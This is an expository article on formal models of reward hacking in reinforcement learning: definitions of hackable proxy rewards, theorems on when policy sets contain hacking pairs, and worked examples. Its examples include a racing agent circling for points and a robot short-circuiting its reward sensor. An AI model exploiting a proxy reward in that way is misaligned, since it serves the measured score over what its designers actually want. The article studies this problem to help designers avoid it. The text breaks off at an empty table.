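# Formal models of reward hacking in reinforcement learning: which sets of policies contain a hacking policy

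## Rewards, policies and the definition of a hackable proxy

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Designers can rarely write down the true reward, which would capture everything they want, so they train the system on a stand-in called the proxy reward. They hope that behaviour that scores well on the proxy also scores well on the true reward. Reward hacking occurs when behaviour scores well on the proxy but poorly on the true reward. In 2016, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI described a well-known case in which an agent playing a boat racing game found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly. It collected a high score while losing every race.

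Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the policy set is the collection of policies under consideration. A proxy is hackable on a policy set if the set contains two policies such that switching from one to the other raises the proxy score and lowers the true score. Whether such a pair exists depends heavily on which policies are in the set.

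### Environments, policies and returns

The standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function R(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ. Skalse and colleagues assume that the sets of states and actions are finite, that there are at least two actions, and that every state is reachable. A reward that also depends on the next state can be converted to R(s, a) by averaging over the possible next states.

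A stationary policy gives the probability of each action as a function of the current state only, while a history-dependent policy may also use what happened earlier. Skalse and colleagues illustrate the difference with a hallway in which an agent can step left or right. If the agent tosses a coin once and keeps walking in the chosen direction, it follows a mixture of "always left" and "always right", which generally requires memory. If it tosses a coin at every step, it follows a stationary policy and wanders aimlessly.

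The return J(π) of a policy π is the expected discounted sum of the rewards it earns. To see what J depends on, define the visit count F(s, a) as the expected discounted number of times that the policy takes action a in state s:

F(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ · P(the policy is in s and takes a at time t).

The expected reward at time t is the sum, over all states and actions, of R(s, a) times the probability of being in s and taking a at that time. Multiply by γᵗ, add up over t, and collect the terms that share the same s and a. The result is

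J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a), or J = R · F for short,

where the sum runs over all states and actions. The reward function supplies one list of numbers, the policy and the environment supply another, and the return is the product of the two lists, entry by entry, added up. Replacing the true reward by a proxy changes R and leaves F alone. Return is therefore linear in the visit counts. If the visit counts of one policy lie exactly halfway between those of two others, its return lies halfway between theirs, and this holds for every reward function at once. When the process never terminates and γ is below 1, the visit counts of any policy sum to 1/(1 − γ); rescaled to sum to one, they form a probability distribution called the occupancy measure.

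Return is linear in a policy's visit counts but generally not in its action probabilities. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, use a small environment that shows the difference. It has one state and two actions, one that loops back to the state and one that ends the episode. A stationary policy that loops with probability p has a visit count of p/(1 − γp) for the loop action. At γ = 0.5, this is 0 for p = 0 and 2 for p = 1, but about 0.67 for p = 0.5, where a linear function would give 1. In general, return is a rational function of the policy, meaning a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities (*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, 2026).

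Laroche and colleagues also prove that in a finite MDP with a discount factor below 1, every history-dependent policy has the same visit counts as some stationary policy. In each state, the stationary policy takes each action with a probability equal to that action's share of the visits to the state. For example, if a policy in the one-state environment loops once and then stops, its visit counts at γ = 0.5 are 1 for looping and 0.5 for stopping, so the matching stationary policy loops with probability 2/3 and stops with probability 1/3. The two policies have the same return under any reward function, even though the original's episodes always last two steps and the stationary policy's vary in length. In the hallway, if the agent starts in the middle, the policy that tosses a single coin matches a stationary policy that randomises only in the middle cell, then goes left everywhere to the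 left of it and right everywhere to the right.

### The definition

Write J₁ for the return under the true reward and J₂ for the return under the proxy. Skalse and colleagues call the two reward functions hackable, relative to an environment and a policy set, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Two policies are a hacking pair if the first has strictly higher expected return than the second under one reward function and strictly lower expected return under the other. The reward functions are unhackable on a set of policies if the set contains no hacking pair. Two policies that tie under one reward function are therefore not a hacking pair, even if one is strictly better under the other.

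Two kinds of unhackable pair are uninteresting. A reward function is trivial on a policy set if it gives every policy in the set the same return. No change of policy within the set can raise the return of a trivial proxy, so the proxy is unhackable but useless. Two reward functions are equivalent on a policy set if they rank all its policies identically, ties included. A proxy equivalent to the true reward is safe because any change of policy that raises the proxy return also raises the true return. A designer would like a proxy between these two cases, one that leaves out some of what matters but never rises when the true return falls.

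Skalse and colleagues call a proxy a simplification of the true reward if it keeps all the ties of the true reward, turns at least one strict preference into a tie, and reverses no strict preference. In symbols, J₁(π) < J₁(π′) must imply J₂(π) ≤ J₂(π′), and J₁(π) = J₁(π′) must imply J₂(π) = J₂(π′), with at least one pair of policies that J₂ ties and J₁ does not. Unhackability is a looser condition because it also allows the proxy to break ties in the true reward.

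### An example with three actions

A simple example environment has one state, three actions a, b and c, and a discount factor of 0, so only the first action counts. The true reward is 0 for a, 1 for b and 3 for c. The proxy reward is 0 for a and 1 for both b and c. A designer might choose this proxy after deciding that b and c are both acceptable and not worth distinguishing.

With a single state and no future steps, the visit counts equal the action probabilities. A policy that takes b with probability p_b and c with probability p_c has a true return of p_b + 3p_c and a proxy return of p_b + p_c.

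| Policy | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| always a | 0 | 0 |
| always b | 1 | 1 |
| always c | 1 | 3 |
| c with probability 0.9, otherwise a | 0.9 | 2.7 |

The policies in the second and fourth rows form a hacking pair. Moving from the mixed policy to "always b" raises the proxy return from 0.9 to 1 and lowers the true return from 2.7 to 1. Shifting 0.9 of probability from c to b lowers the true return by 1.8 but leaves the proxy return unchanged, because the proxy gives both actions the same reward. Shifting the remaining 0.1 from a to b adds 0.1 to both returns.

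The same arithmetic applies to every hacking pair in this environment. For the proxy return to rise while the true return falls, the probability of c must drop by some amount d and the probability of b must grow by more than d but less than 3d. In the pair above, d is 0.9 and the probability of b grows by 1, which lies between 0.9 and 2.7.

The same two reward functions have no hacking pair on some smaller policy sets. Among the three deterministic policies, "always a", "always b" and "always c", the true reward ranks a below b and b below c, while the proxy ranks a lowest and ties b with c. The proxy is therefore a simplification of the true reward on this set. Among the policies that never take a, the proxy return is always 1, so the proxy is trivial.

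### Symmetry and the path of training

The definition is symmetric in the two reward functions, because swapping the names of π and π′ turns the condition "proxy up, true down" into "true up, proxy down". This is odd, since only the true reward represents what people want. Skalse and colleagues considered breaking the symmetry by looking only at sequences of policies along which the proxy return rises, but this changes nothing, because any hacking pair, put in order of increasing proxy return, is already such a sequence.

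Unhackability is not transitive. A constant reward is unhackable with every reward function, including the true reward (0, 1, 3) and its negative (0, −1, −3). But those two are hackable with each other, because they rank every pair of policies in opposite orders. A designer therefore cannot prove that a proxy is unhackable with the true reward by connecting them through a chain of intermediate rewards, each unhackable with the next.

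The definition also assumes nothing about the path that training takes. Skalse and colleagues use "optimising" to mean any search that tends to move towards policies with higher proxy return, whether or not it reaches the best one. They prefer not to base a guarantee on how optimisation behaves in deep reinforcement learning, because it is poorly understood and its results are erratic. In the three-action example, suppose that training has reached the policy that takes c with probability 0.9 and a otherwise. Training could gain the last 0.1 of proxy return by moving to "always c", which raises the true return to 3, or to "always b", which lowers it to 1. Both policies maximise the proxy return, so the proxy gives no reason to prefer either.

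If a pair is unhackable, no training method confined to the policy set can raise the proxy return while lowering the true one. Hackability means only that some change of policy would do so, not that training would make that change. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is "strict, arguably too strict", and their main concern is its symmetry. Many pairs of policies that count as hacking include one with high true return and low proxy return that training would never find, such as that of an agent that happens to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. They add, plausibly, that if a policy with low proxy return and high true return is simple, training may pass through it early, and the designers may come to trust the proxy just before further optimisation makes things worse.

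The definition also does not depend on the size of the loss. A fall in true return of 0.001 makes a hacking pair just as a fall of 1.7 does, and neither figure shows whether the resulting policy is worse than having no agent. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, propose that comparison as the threshold for harm. They call the return with no agent deployed the baseline value, and performance below it detrimental. If doing nothing in the three-action example amounts to taking action a, the baseline value is 0, so the hack lowers the true return from 2.7 to 1 but leaves it above the baseline.

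The definition is strict but still in use. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls it canonical and applies it to a set of only two policies, the optimal policy for a learned proxy and a reference policy for comparison. The paper's proof that no hacking occurs on this set covers the switch between those two policies, but not the policies that training might pass through on the way.

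### Earlier models

Two earlier formal models addressed the same problem differently. The first comes from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), in which Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues extended the MDP with a corruption function that turns the true reward of each state into the reward the agent observes. In one example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and yields the maximum reading. They measured an agent by its worst-case regret over a class of possible environments, where regret is the true reward the agent forgoes compared with an optimal agent that knows the environment.

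The first theorem in "Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" is a no-free-lunch result. If every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half the highest worst-case regret of any policy. The proof pairs each environment with another in which a true reward of r becomes 1 − r and the corruption function is adjusted so that the observed rewards stay the same. The agent therefore behaves the same way in both, and whatever it gains in one it loses in the other. The paper acknowledges that this is unsurprising, since with unrestricted corruption the observed reward carries no information about the true one.

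Everitt and colleagues' second negative result holds even when the number of corrupt states is limited, the agent can reach any state and stay there, and high rewards are common. They constructed classes of environments in which an agent that maximises observed reward has an average regret per step of 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of states not known to be safe. The worst possible regret per step is 1. An agent that uses observed rewards only as evidence about the true reward generally does no better, because it cannot find out which states are corrupt.

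Two remedies follow from this analysis, and the first is richer feedback. If at most q states are corrupt, and the agent can learn each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q different states, a majority vote recovers the true reward. The second is to optimise less hard, by choosing at random among all states whose observed reward exceeds a threshold. Under the same favourable assumptions, if 0.1% of states are corrupt, a suitable threshold keeps the average regret to about 0.06.

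Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied proxies that omit attributes a person cares about. In their model, the person cares about L attributes of the world and prefers more of each, while a robot receives a proxy that depends on fewer than L of them. Resources are limited, so raising some attributes eventually requires lowering others. Lowering an omitted attribute doesn't reduce the proxy, so the robot can take resources from it to raise the attributes that the proxy includes. If the optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value.

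Whether this is disastrous depends on how much the omitted attributes matter when they run low. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the exact condition: for every level of utility, the set of feasible states with at least that utility must be compact (closed and bounded). Loosely, any large enough change to the world must be either impossible or bad. When the condition holds, optimising any fixed incomplete proxy eventually drives utility below any given level, provided that the omitted attributes can fall far enough. When it fails, at least one incomplete proxy can be optimised in some way without this happening. Diminishing returns to each attribute, together with some technical assumptions, guarantee the condition.

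In their worked example, the designer of a content recommender values advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being equally. When the proxy includes only the first two, overall utility rises, levels off and then falls. The same happens with every other pair of attributes. Holding the omitted attributes fixed prevents the decline. Under further assumptions, letting the designer replace the proxy at regular intervals also prevents it.

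Both models rely on specific assumptions to reach strong conclusions. Everitt and colleagues assume a class of environments that the agent cannot tell apart, and their theorems concern the worst member of the class. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume scarce resources and an optimiser that raises the proxy to its maximum. The 2022 definition, unlike either model, can be applied to any two reward functions in an arbitrary MDP, because it depends only on whether their complete rankings of a policy set ever conflict. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) accordingly describes the 2022 theorems as results on the existence of hacking policies across different policy sets.

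Comparing rankings ignores magnitudes, which regret and utility both keep. But it requires no assumption about how the proxy went wrong, and it makes the policy set an explicit part of every claim. The policy set matters because, as Skalse and colleagues proved, two rewards are unhackable on the set of all stationary policies only if they are equivalent or at least one is trivial. A later definition keeps more of the magnitudes by measuring hacking against a reference policy.

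## All stochastic policies

If a designer places no limits on an agent's behaviour, the policy set contains every policy, including those that choose actions at random. Skalse and colleagues proved that the only unhackable pairs of rewards on this set are the trivial and the equivalent ones. The proof is short for policies with memory but requires more geometry for stationary ones.

### Policies with memory

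Suppose two reward functions are non-trivial and unhackable on the set of all history-dependent policies. Then some policy maximises both returns. If none did, any policy that maximises J₁ would have a strictly higher J₁ but a strictly lower J₂ than any policy that maximises J₂, so the two would be a hacking pair. By the same reasoning, some policy minimises both returns. Call these two policies the best and the worst.

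Suppose an agent tosses a biased coin once, before its first action. With probability λ it follows the best policy for the whole episode, and otherwise it follows the worst. Under either reward function, the return of this mixture lies a fraction λ of the way from the lowest return to the highest. Neither reward is trivial, so both returns rise strictly with λ. Any other policy π therefore has the same true return as the mixture at exactly one value of λ, called α, and the same proxy return at exactly one value, called β.

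If α is less than β, let δ be the midpoint between them. The mixture with λ = δ has a higher true return than π, because δ is above α, and a lower proxy return, because δ is below β, so the two policies are a hacking pair. If α is greater than β, the mixture has a lower true return and a higher proxy return than π, so they are again a hacking pair. For unhackable rewards, α must therefore equal β for every policy, so the two rewards rank all policies identically.

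The three-action example from the previous section illustrates the argument. Actions a, b and c have true rewards of 0, 1 and 3 and proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 1. "Always c" is best under both rewards and "always a" is worst. "Always b" has a true return of 1, a third of the way from the worst to the best, and a proxy return of 1, which equals the best. So α is 1/3, β is 1 and δ is 2/3. The mixture with λ = 2/3 takes c with probability 2/3 and a otherwise, for a true return of 2 and a proxy return of 2/3. Moving from this mixture to "always b" raises the proxy return to 1 and lowers the true return to 1.

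That example has one state and one step, so the agent has nothing to remember. In general, the agent must remember how the coin landed, and a stationary policy doesn't allow that. The hallway example showed that averaging the action probabilities of the best and worst policies is no substitute.

The theorem of Laroche and colleagues on visit counts closes this gap for the set of all stationary policies, because it supplies a stationary policy that can take the mixture's place in the argument. (Laroche and colleagues knew of no earlier formal proof, but *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) draws on earlier versions by Borkar in 1988 and by Feinberg and Rothblum in 2012.)

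The repair does not extend to smaller policy sets. The set of policies close to some starting policy, for example, may have no best or worst policy, and it may not contain the stationary policies that replace the mixtures. Skalse and colleagues therefore used a different argument, which works for any set that contains some policy and every policy sufficiently close to it.

### The theorem for stationary policies

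A set of stationary policies is open if, for each policy in the set, every sufficiently small shift of probability between actions gives another policy in the set. Every policy in an open set therefore takes every action with positive probability in every state, since a probability of zero cannot decrease. Conversely, the set of all such policies is open. I will call these policies fully random, although some of them are nearly deterministic.

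Skalse and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that if a policy set contains an open set, then any two reward functions that are non-trivial and unhackable on the policy set are equivalent on it. The open set can be tiny, and the rest of the policy set can have any shape. The theorem applies to the set of all stationary policies, because that set contains the fully random ones, and to many smaller sets, including the near-optimal policies.

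### Proof by level sets

The proof compares the number of degrees of freedom in a policy with the number in its visit counts. A stationary policy consists of |S||A| probabilities, where |S| is the number of states and |A| is the number of actions. The probabilities in each state sum to one, so only m = |S|(|A| − 1) can vary freely.

The visit counts are also |S||A| numbers, and they obey |S| equations. An agent can be in a state only because it started there or because it arrived from somewhere, so for every state s′,

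Σₐ F(s′, a) = P(start in s′) + γ Σ F(s, a) · P(s′ | s, a),

where the second sum runs over all states s and actions a. When γ is below 1, these equations are independent, and they leave |S||A| − |S| = m numbers free. The visit counts of all policies therefore lie in a flat space of m dimensions. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, describe their shape: they fill a convex polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, whose corners are the visit counts of deterministic policies.

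The first step of the proof is to show that an open set of policies has an open set of visit counts. A fully random policy visits every state, so its visit counts determine it:

π(a | s) = F(s, a) / Σₐ′ F(s, a′).

No two policies in an open set can then share visit counts, and the visit counts change continuously with the policy. A continuous one-to-one map from an open part of m-dimensional space into m-dimensional space has an open image (a theorem of topology called invariance of domain). So if we slightly change the visit counts of a policy in the open set, and they still satisfy the equations above, they are the visit counts of another policy in the set.

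The second step takes a policy in the open set and compares the points in the m-dimensional space that have the same true return as this policy with those that have the same proxy return. Return is linear in the visit counts and the true reward is non-trivial, so the points with the same true return form a hyperplane (a line if m is 2, a plane if m is 3). The points with the same proxy return also form a hyperplane, and both hyperplanes pass through the chosen policy's point. If the hyperplanes differ, they divide the neighbourhood of that point into four wedges. In one wedge, the true return is lower than the chosen policy's and the proxy return is higher. Because the set of visit counts is open, some policies in the set fall in that wedge, and each forms a hacking pair with the chosen policy. The two hyperplanes must therefore be the same if the rewards are unhackable.

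In the three-action example, m is 2, so the hyperplanes are lines. The uniform policy takes each action with probability 1/3. Increasing the probability of b by 0.02 and decreasing those of a and c by 0.01 each raises the proxy return by 0.01 and lowers the true return by 0.01. Any smaller shift in the same proportions also raises the proxy return and lowers the true return, so every neighbourhood of the uniform policy contains a hacking pair.

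The third step extends the result from the open part to the whole policy set. Let f and f′ be the visit counts of any two policies in the set that tie under the true reward, and let f̂ be the visit counts of some policy in the open part. Moving a small fraction δ of the way from f̂ towards f, and the same fraction of the way from f̂ towards f′, gives two new points. If δ is small enough, both points are the visit counts of policies in the open part. The points differ by δ(f′ − f), so they tie under the true reward and lie on one true-return hyperplane. By the second step, this is also a proxy-return hyperplane, so they tie under the proxy. The proxy return of δ(f′ − f) is therefore zero, and so is that of f′ − f, so the two original policies also tie under the proxy.

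The same reasoning with the rewards swapped shows that every tie under the proxy is also a tie under the true reward. The two rewards therefore have the same ties. Because they are unhackable, they also never rank two policies in strictly opposite orders, so they rank all stochastic policies identically.

### Proof by gradients

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* contains a second proof, designed to cover errors in the transition probabilities as well as the reward. Return is linear in the reward function but not in the transition probabilities, so the paper treats the return J as a function of the policy and studies its gradient ∇J, which measures how fast the return changes at each policy as each free action probability changes.

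The paper's first lemma is that return is a rational function of the policy. Let P be the policy's matrix of transition probabilities between states, r the list of expected immediate rewards in each state, and V the list of expected returns from each state. Then (I − γP)V = r, where I is the identity matrix. The entries of P and r are linear in the action probabilities, so by Cramer's rule each entry of V is a ratio of two determinants that are polynomials in those probabilities. The denominator is never zero when γ is below 1, so return is analytic in the policy. An analytic function on a connected domain is zero everywhere if it is zero throughout a small open region. The proof uses this property to extend a fact about a small open set of policies to all fully random ones.

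The second lemma is a local one: an open set of policies contains a hacking pair if, at some policy π in the set, a direction of change v raises J₁ and lowers J₂. For small ε > 0, the true returns of π + εv and π − εv differ by about 2ε∇J₁ · v, which is positive, and their proxy returns differ by about 2ε∇J₂ · v, which is negative. The errors in these approximations shrink like ε², so the differences have these signs when ε is small enough. Because the set is open, it also contains both policies for small enough ε.

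The third lemma covers the case in which no such direction exists. If the two gradients point in the same direction at every policy in the open set where neither is zero, then the two returns rank all policies in the full set identically. The proof has several steps:

1. Because return is analytic, the gradients are parallel at every fully random policy, including those outside the open set.
2. Neither gradient is ever zero at a fully random policy. Small changes of policy produce every small change of visit counts that the environment allows, and a non-trivial reward gives some of those changes a non-zero return.
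3. We can therefore write ∇J₂ = λ∇J₁, where λ varies continuously from policy to policy and is never zero. It is positive on the open set, so it is positive everywhere.
4. The fully random policies with a given value of J₁ form a connected set, because in terms of visit counts they are a flat slice through a convex solid. One can move between any two of them without changing J₁. Since the gradients are parallel, J₂ does not change along the way either.
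5. J₂ is therefore a function of J₁, and it is strictly increasing because λ is positive. Policies that never take some action are limits of fully random ones, so the result holds for them too.

The theorem follows by cases. If the gradients are not parallel at some policy in the open set, some direction v satisfies ∇J₁ · v = 1 and ∇J₂ · v = −1, so there is a hacking pair by the local lemma. If they point in opposite directions at some policy, moving along v = ∇J₁ increases J₁ and decreases J₂, so the same lemma applies. If they point in the same direction wherever neither is zero, the returns are equivalent by the third lemma. So whenever two returns are non-trivial and not equivalent, the policy set contains a hacking pair.

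This proof requires return to be linear in the visit counts, but not in the reward. Without linearity in the visit counts, the slices in step 4 might not be flat and could split into separate pieces. The proof also uses Skalse and colleagues' result that fully random policies correspond one-to-one with their visit counts, so it is better seen as a generalisation of their theorem than as an independent check on it.

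For two reward functions in the same environment, the local lemma implies a stronger result than the theorem. Each return has a constant gradient in the space of visit counts. If the two gradients do not point in the same direction at one fully random policy, they do not at any other, so there is a hacking pair close to every fully random policy. Neural-network policies usually convert scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which never assigns an action a probability of exactly zero, so these policies are fully random. In an environment covered by the theorem, some small change to such a policy would always raise the proxy return and lower the true return.

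Training does not necessarily make that change. In the three-action example, starting from equal probabilities, the proxy return rises fastest when probability moves from a to b and c in equal amounts, and this also raises the true return.

### Which proxies are safe

Theorem 1 leaves equivalent proxies as the only useful safe ones, and the proof shows what they look like. If two linear functions share the same hyperplanes, one is a multiple of the other plus a constant:

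J₂ = αJ₁ + β.

A negative α would reverse every strict preference, and an α of zero would make the proxy trivial, so α is positive. In an environment with one state and no future, a policy is a lottery over actions. The formula is then the standard result from decision theory that a ranking of lotteries determines a utility function up to a positive scale and an added constant.

A designer can therefore multiply the true reward by a positive number, or add something that shifts the return of every policy by the same amount, without changing how it ranks policies. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) proved that two reward functions rank all policies identically if and only if three operations can turn one into the other. They were studying how to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour, where it matters how wrong an inference can be before it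 changes the ranking of policies. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) builds on this theorem and on a measure of distance between reward functions that is zero exactly when the rankings agree.

One of the operations is positive rescaling. Another, called S′-redistribution, changes how the reward for an action depends on the next state without changing its average. It has no effect on R(s, a), which is already an average over next states. The remaining operation is potential shaping, which assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ to

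R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The added terms cancel over an episode, except for the potential of the starting state. When the agent enters a state, it gains γ times the state's potential, and when it leaves one step later, it loses the full potential, discounted by the same factor γ. The policy doesn't affect where the agent starts, so the shaping shifts every policy's return by the same amount.

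A trivial reward need not be constant, because the terms added by shaping can differ greatly between states and actions and still give every policy the same return. The abstract of *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse et al., NeurIPS 2022) is therefore a loose summary of the paper's theorem. It states that two rewards can be unhackable on the set of all stochastic policies only if one of them is constant. This leaves out non-constant trivial rewards and equivalent pairs, such as a reward and its double.

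The cancellation depends on computing the shaping terms with the same discount factor as the returns. Suppose that one state has potential 10, all others have potential 0, and the designer computes the shaping terms without discounting, while returns are discounted at 0.9. An agent that enters the state on its first move gains 10. When it leaves at the next step it loses 10, which discounting reduces to 9, so the visit earns a net 1. A policy that keeps returning earns a smaller amount on each later visit. Skalse and Abate proved that shaping with the wrong discount factor can change which policies are optimal, except in environments where actions do not affect the next state.

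*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that an added reward preserves the ranking of policies for every original reward if and only if every policy is optimal under the added reward alone. Any bonus that distinguishes between policies will therefore change the ranking under some true reward, so a designer who is unsure of the true reward can't assume that such a bonus is harmless.

### How rare safe proxies are

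The following dimension count is derived from Skalse and Abate's lemmas, which they did not use for this purpose. A reward function R(s, a) has one entry for each state-action pair, so reward functions form a space of |S||A| dimensions. Skalse and Abate proved that the reward functions that match a given reward function's return on every policy form a flat space of |S| − 1 dimensions. They come from shaping the given function with potentials that average to zero over the starting states. Allowing all returns to shift by a common amount β adds one dimension. If the true reward is non-trivial, allowing the scale α to vary adds another, so the safe set has |S| + 1 dimensions. Trivial proxies correspond to α = 0 and form the boundary of the safe set.

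| States | Actions | Entries in the reward function | Dimensions of the safe set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 10 | 4 | 40 | 11 |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 101 |

The two numbers are equal only when |S|(|A| − 1) = 1, that is, when there is one state and two actions. In that case a policy is a single probability, and a reward function matters only through which action it ranks higher. A proxy that ranks the actions the same way as the true reward is therefore equivalent to it, even if the proxy's difference in reward between the actions is badly wrong.

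In every other environment, the safe set has fewer dimensions than the space around it, like a line in a plane, so it has zero volume. A proxy that equals the true reward plus independent Gaussian noise in each entry is therefore hackable with probability one. This supports Skalse and colleagues' remark that learned reward functions are "almost certainly hackable", at least when the learning errors have no special structure.

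In the three-action example, a proxy is safe only if its reward for b is at least as high as its reward for a, and the difference between its rewards for c and a is exactly three times the difference between its rewards for b and a. The proxies (0, 2, 6) and (5, 6, 8) meet this condition, but (0, 1, 2.9) does not. Under that proxy, switching from a policy that chooses c with probability 0.34 and a otherwise to one that always chooses b raises the proxy return from 0.986 to 1 but lowers the true return from 1.02 to 1.

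The loss in that switch is 0.02, and every hacking pair for this proxy loses less than 0.035. For the original proxy, (0, 1, 1), the loss can come arbitrarily close to 2. The theorem puts both proxies in the same class, although only the original should worry a designer.

If every policy's proxy return is within ε of its true return, switching to a policy with a higher proxy return cannot lower the true return by as much as 2ε, because each of the two proxy returns is off by at most ε. But small errors in the reward can add up over time. If each entry of the reward function is off by at most e, the proxy and true returns can differ by up to e/(1 − γ), and the bound on the loss becomes 2e/(1 − γ). With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, this bound is 200e.

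Karwowski and colleagues measure how far a proxy is from the true reward with an angle. They project both reward functions onto the directions in which visit counts can vary, which removes any shaping, and take the angle between the projections. They prove that the angle is zero if and only if the two rewards rank all policies identically. In the three-action example, the angle to the true reward is about 41 degrees for the proxy (0, 1, 1) and about 0.7 degrees for (0, 1, 2.9). Theorem 1 implies that, on the set of all stationary policies, any two non-trivial rewards with a non-zero angle between them are hackable. The angle gives some idea of how serious their disagreement is.

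### Why randomisation matters

In general, two nontrivial functions can avoid strict disagreement without being equivalent. ReLU and tanh, both common in neural networks, are an example. ReLU(x) equals x for positive numbers and 0 for all others, while tanh(x) rises steadily from −1 to 1. No two numbers x and y satisfy ReLU(x) > ReLU(y) and tanh(x) < tanh(y), so the functions never strictly disagree. They are not equivalent, because ReLU gives all negative numbers the same value and tanh does not. If x described an outcome and these were the two rewards, ReLU would be a simplification of tanh.

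ReLU and tanh can rank options differently once an agent can randomise between outcomes. Compare the certain outcome x = 0.5 with a gamble that yields x = 3 with probability 0.2 and x = 0 otherwise. ReLU gives the certain outcome 0.5 and the gamble an expected score of 0.6, while tanh gives them about 0.46 and 0.20. The two functions rank every pair of fixed outcomes the same way but rank this gamble differently, because expected scores depend on the gaps between the outcomes' scores as well as their order.

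Skalse and colleagues illustrate the same problem with an agent that can move left, move right or stay still, and whose reward depends on its position. The true reward follows a bell curve, and the proxy is a step function that looks like a coarser version of the curve. From a certain position, moving to one of two other positions with equal probability has a higher true return than staying, but a lower proxy return. Rounding off a reward function is therefore unsafe when the agent can randomise. Without randomisation, the agent has only finitely many stationary policies, and non-trivial unhackable proxies that are not equivalent to the true reward generally exist.

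### Assumptions

Skalse and colleagues assume nothing about the transition probabilities except that every state is reachable. If the agent could never reach some state, its behaviour there would not affect the visit counts, and the formula that recovers a policy from its visit counts would divide by zero. The assumption matters little, because one can delete the unreachable states and apply the theorem to the rest. The proxy may then assign any reward to the deleted states.

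Both proofs, as written, require a discount factor γ below 1. Skalse and colleagues' general set-up allows γ = 1, but their proof uses the fact that visit counts sum to 1/(1 − γ), which is finite only when γ < 1. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* excludes γ = 1 from the start. Both papers also assume finitely many states and actions, since their geometric arguments use a finite-dimensional space, and leave continuous environments to future work.

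The assumption most likely to fail in practice is that rewards are Markov, meaning that the reward at each step depends only on the current state and action, and possibly the next state. Suppose a designer wants a robot to deliver a parcel without entering the bedroom. The reward for delivery then depends on where the robot has been. The designer can make the reward Markov by adding to the state a record of whether the robot has entered the bedroom. If the robot can observe this record, Theorem 1 applies to the enlarged environment. If it cannot, it must choose actions with the same probabilities in any two states that differ only in the record. The set of policies that meet this constraint contains no open subset of the enlarged environment's policies, so Theorem 1 does not settle whether it contains a hacking pair.

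## Smaller infinite sets of policies

The set of all stationary policies includes many that no competent training method would produce, such as those that earn very little proxy reward or act almost at random. Skalse and colleagues considered excluding each of these two kinds. Hacking pairs remain in both cases, so a designer can't ignore them all as involving only policies that training would never produce.

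### Nearly optimal policies

Skalse and colleagues call a policy ε-suboptimal if its return is within ε of the best possible return:

J(π) ≥ J(π*) − ε, where π* is an optimal policy.

They mean the proxy return, since they would not expect a good learning algorithm to settle on a policy that scores badly on the proxy. The first half of their Corollary 2 states that, for every ε > 0, any two reward functions that are non-trivial and unhackable on the set of ε-suboptimal policies are equivalent on that set.

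Theorem 1 applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, so it applies to the ε-suboptimal policies if some of them form an open set. One such open set consists of the policies that give every action positive probability and depart from a fixed deterministic optimal policy with probability less than η in each state. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, each departure lowers the expected return by at most 1/(1 − γ), and the expected discounted number of departures is less than η/(1 − γ), so the return drops by less than η/(1 − γ)². These policies are therefore all ε-suboptimal if η is at most ε(1 − γ)². They form an open set because only strict inequalities define it. The set can be very small. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, returns can be at most 100, and the largest η that satisfies this bound is 0.0001.

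In the three-action example, the true rewards for a, b and c are 0, 1 and 3, and the proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 1. The best proxy return is 1, so a policy is ε-suboptimal if it takes a with probability at most ε. One such policy takes c with probability 1 − ε and a otherwise, and another always takes b. Moving from the first to the second raises the proxy return from 1 − ε to 1 and changes the true return from 3 − 3ε to 1. The true return falls when 0 < ε < 2/3, so the two policies are a hacking pair for every ε in that range. Sets with a larger ε contain the same pairs.

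The true loss in this pair is 2 − 3ε, which approaches 2 as ε shrinks. Tightening the restriction therefore does not reduce the worst loss. It only reduces the proxy gain, which can't exceed ε. Both policies also score almost as high on the proxy as any policy can, which weakens one objection to the definition, that many hacking pairs include a policy with low proxy return that training would never find.

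The result changes abruptly at ε = 0, where the set contains only the policies that never take a. The proxy is trivial on these policies, so no hacking pair exists, even though the true return still ranges from 1 to 3.

The same reasoning gives the worst loss for other proxies. As ε approaches 0, the largest loss in any hacking pair approaches the gap between the highest and lowest true returns among policies that maximise the proxy exactly. The limit can't exceed this gap, because the visit counts of ε-suboptimal policies approach those of the maximisers. A hacking pair can come arbitrarily close to the gap if it consists of the maximiser with the lowest true return and a very slightly altered version of the one with the highest, changed so that its proxy return falls below the maximum.

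| Proxy reward for a, b, c | Policies that maximise the proxy | Their true return | Largest loss as ε approaches 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
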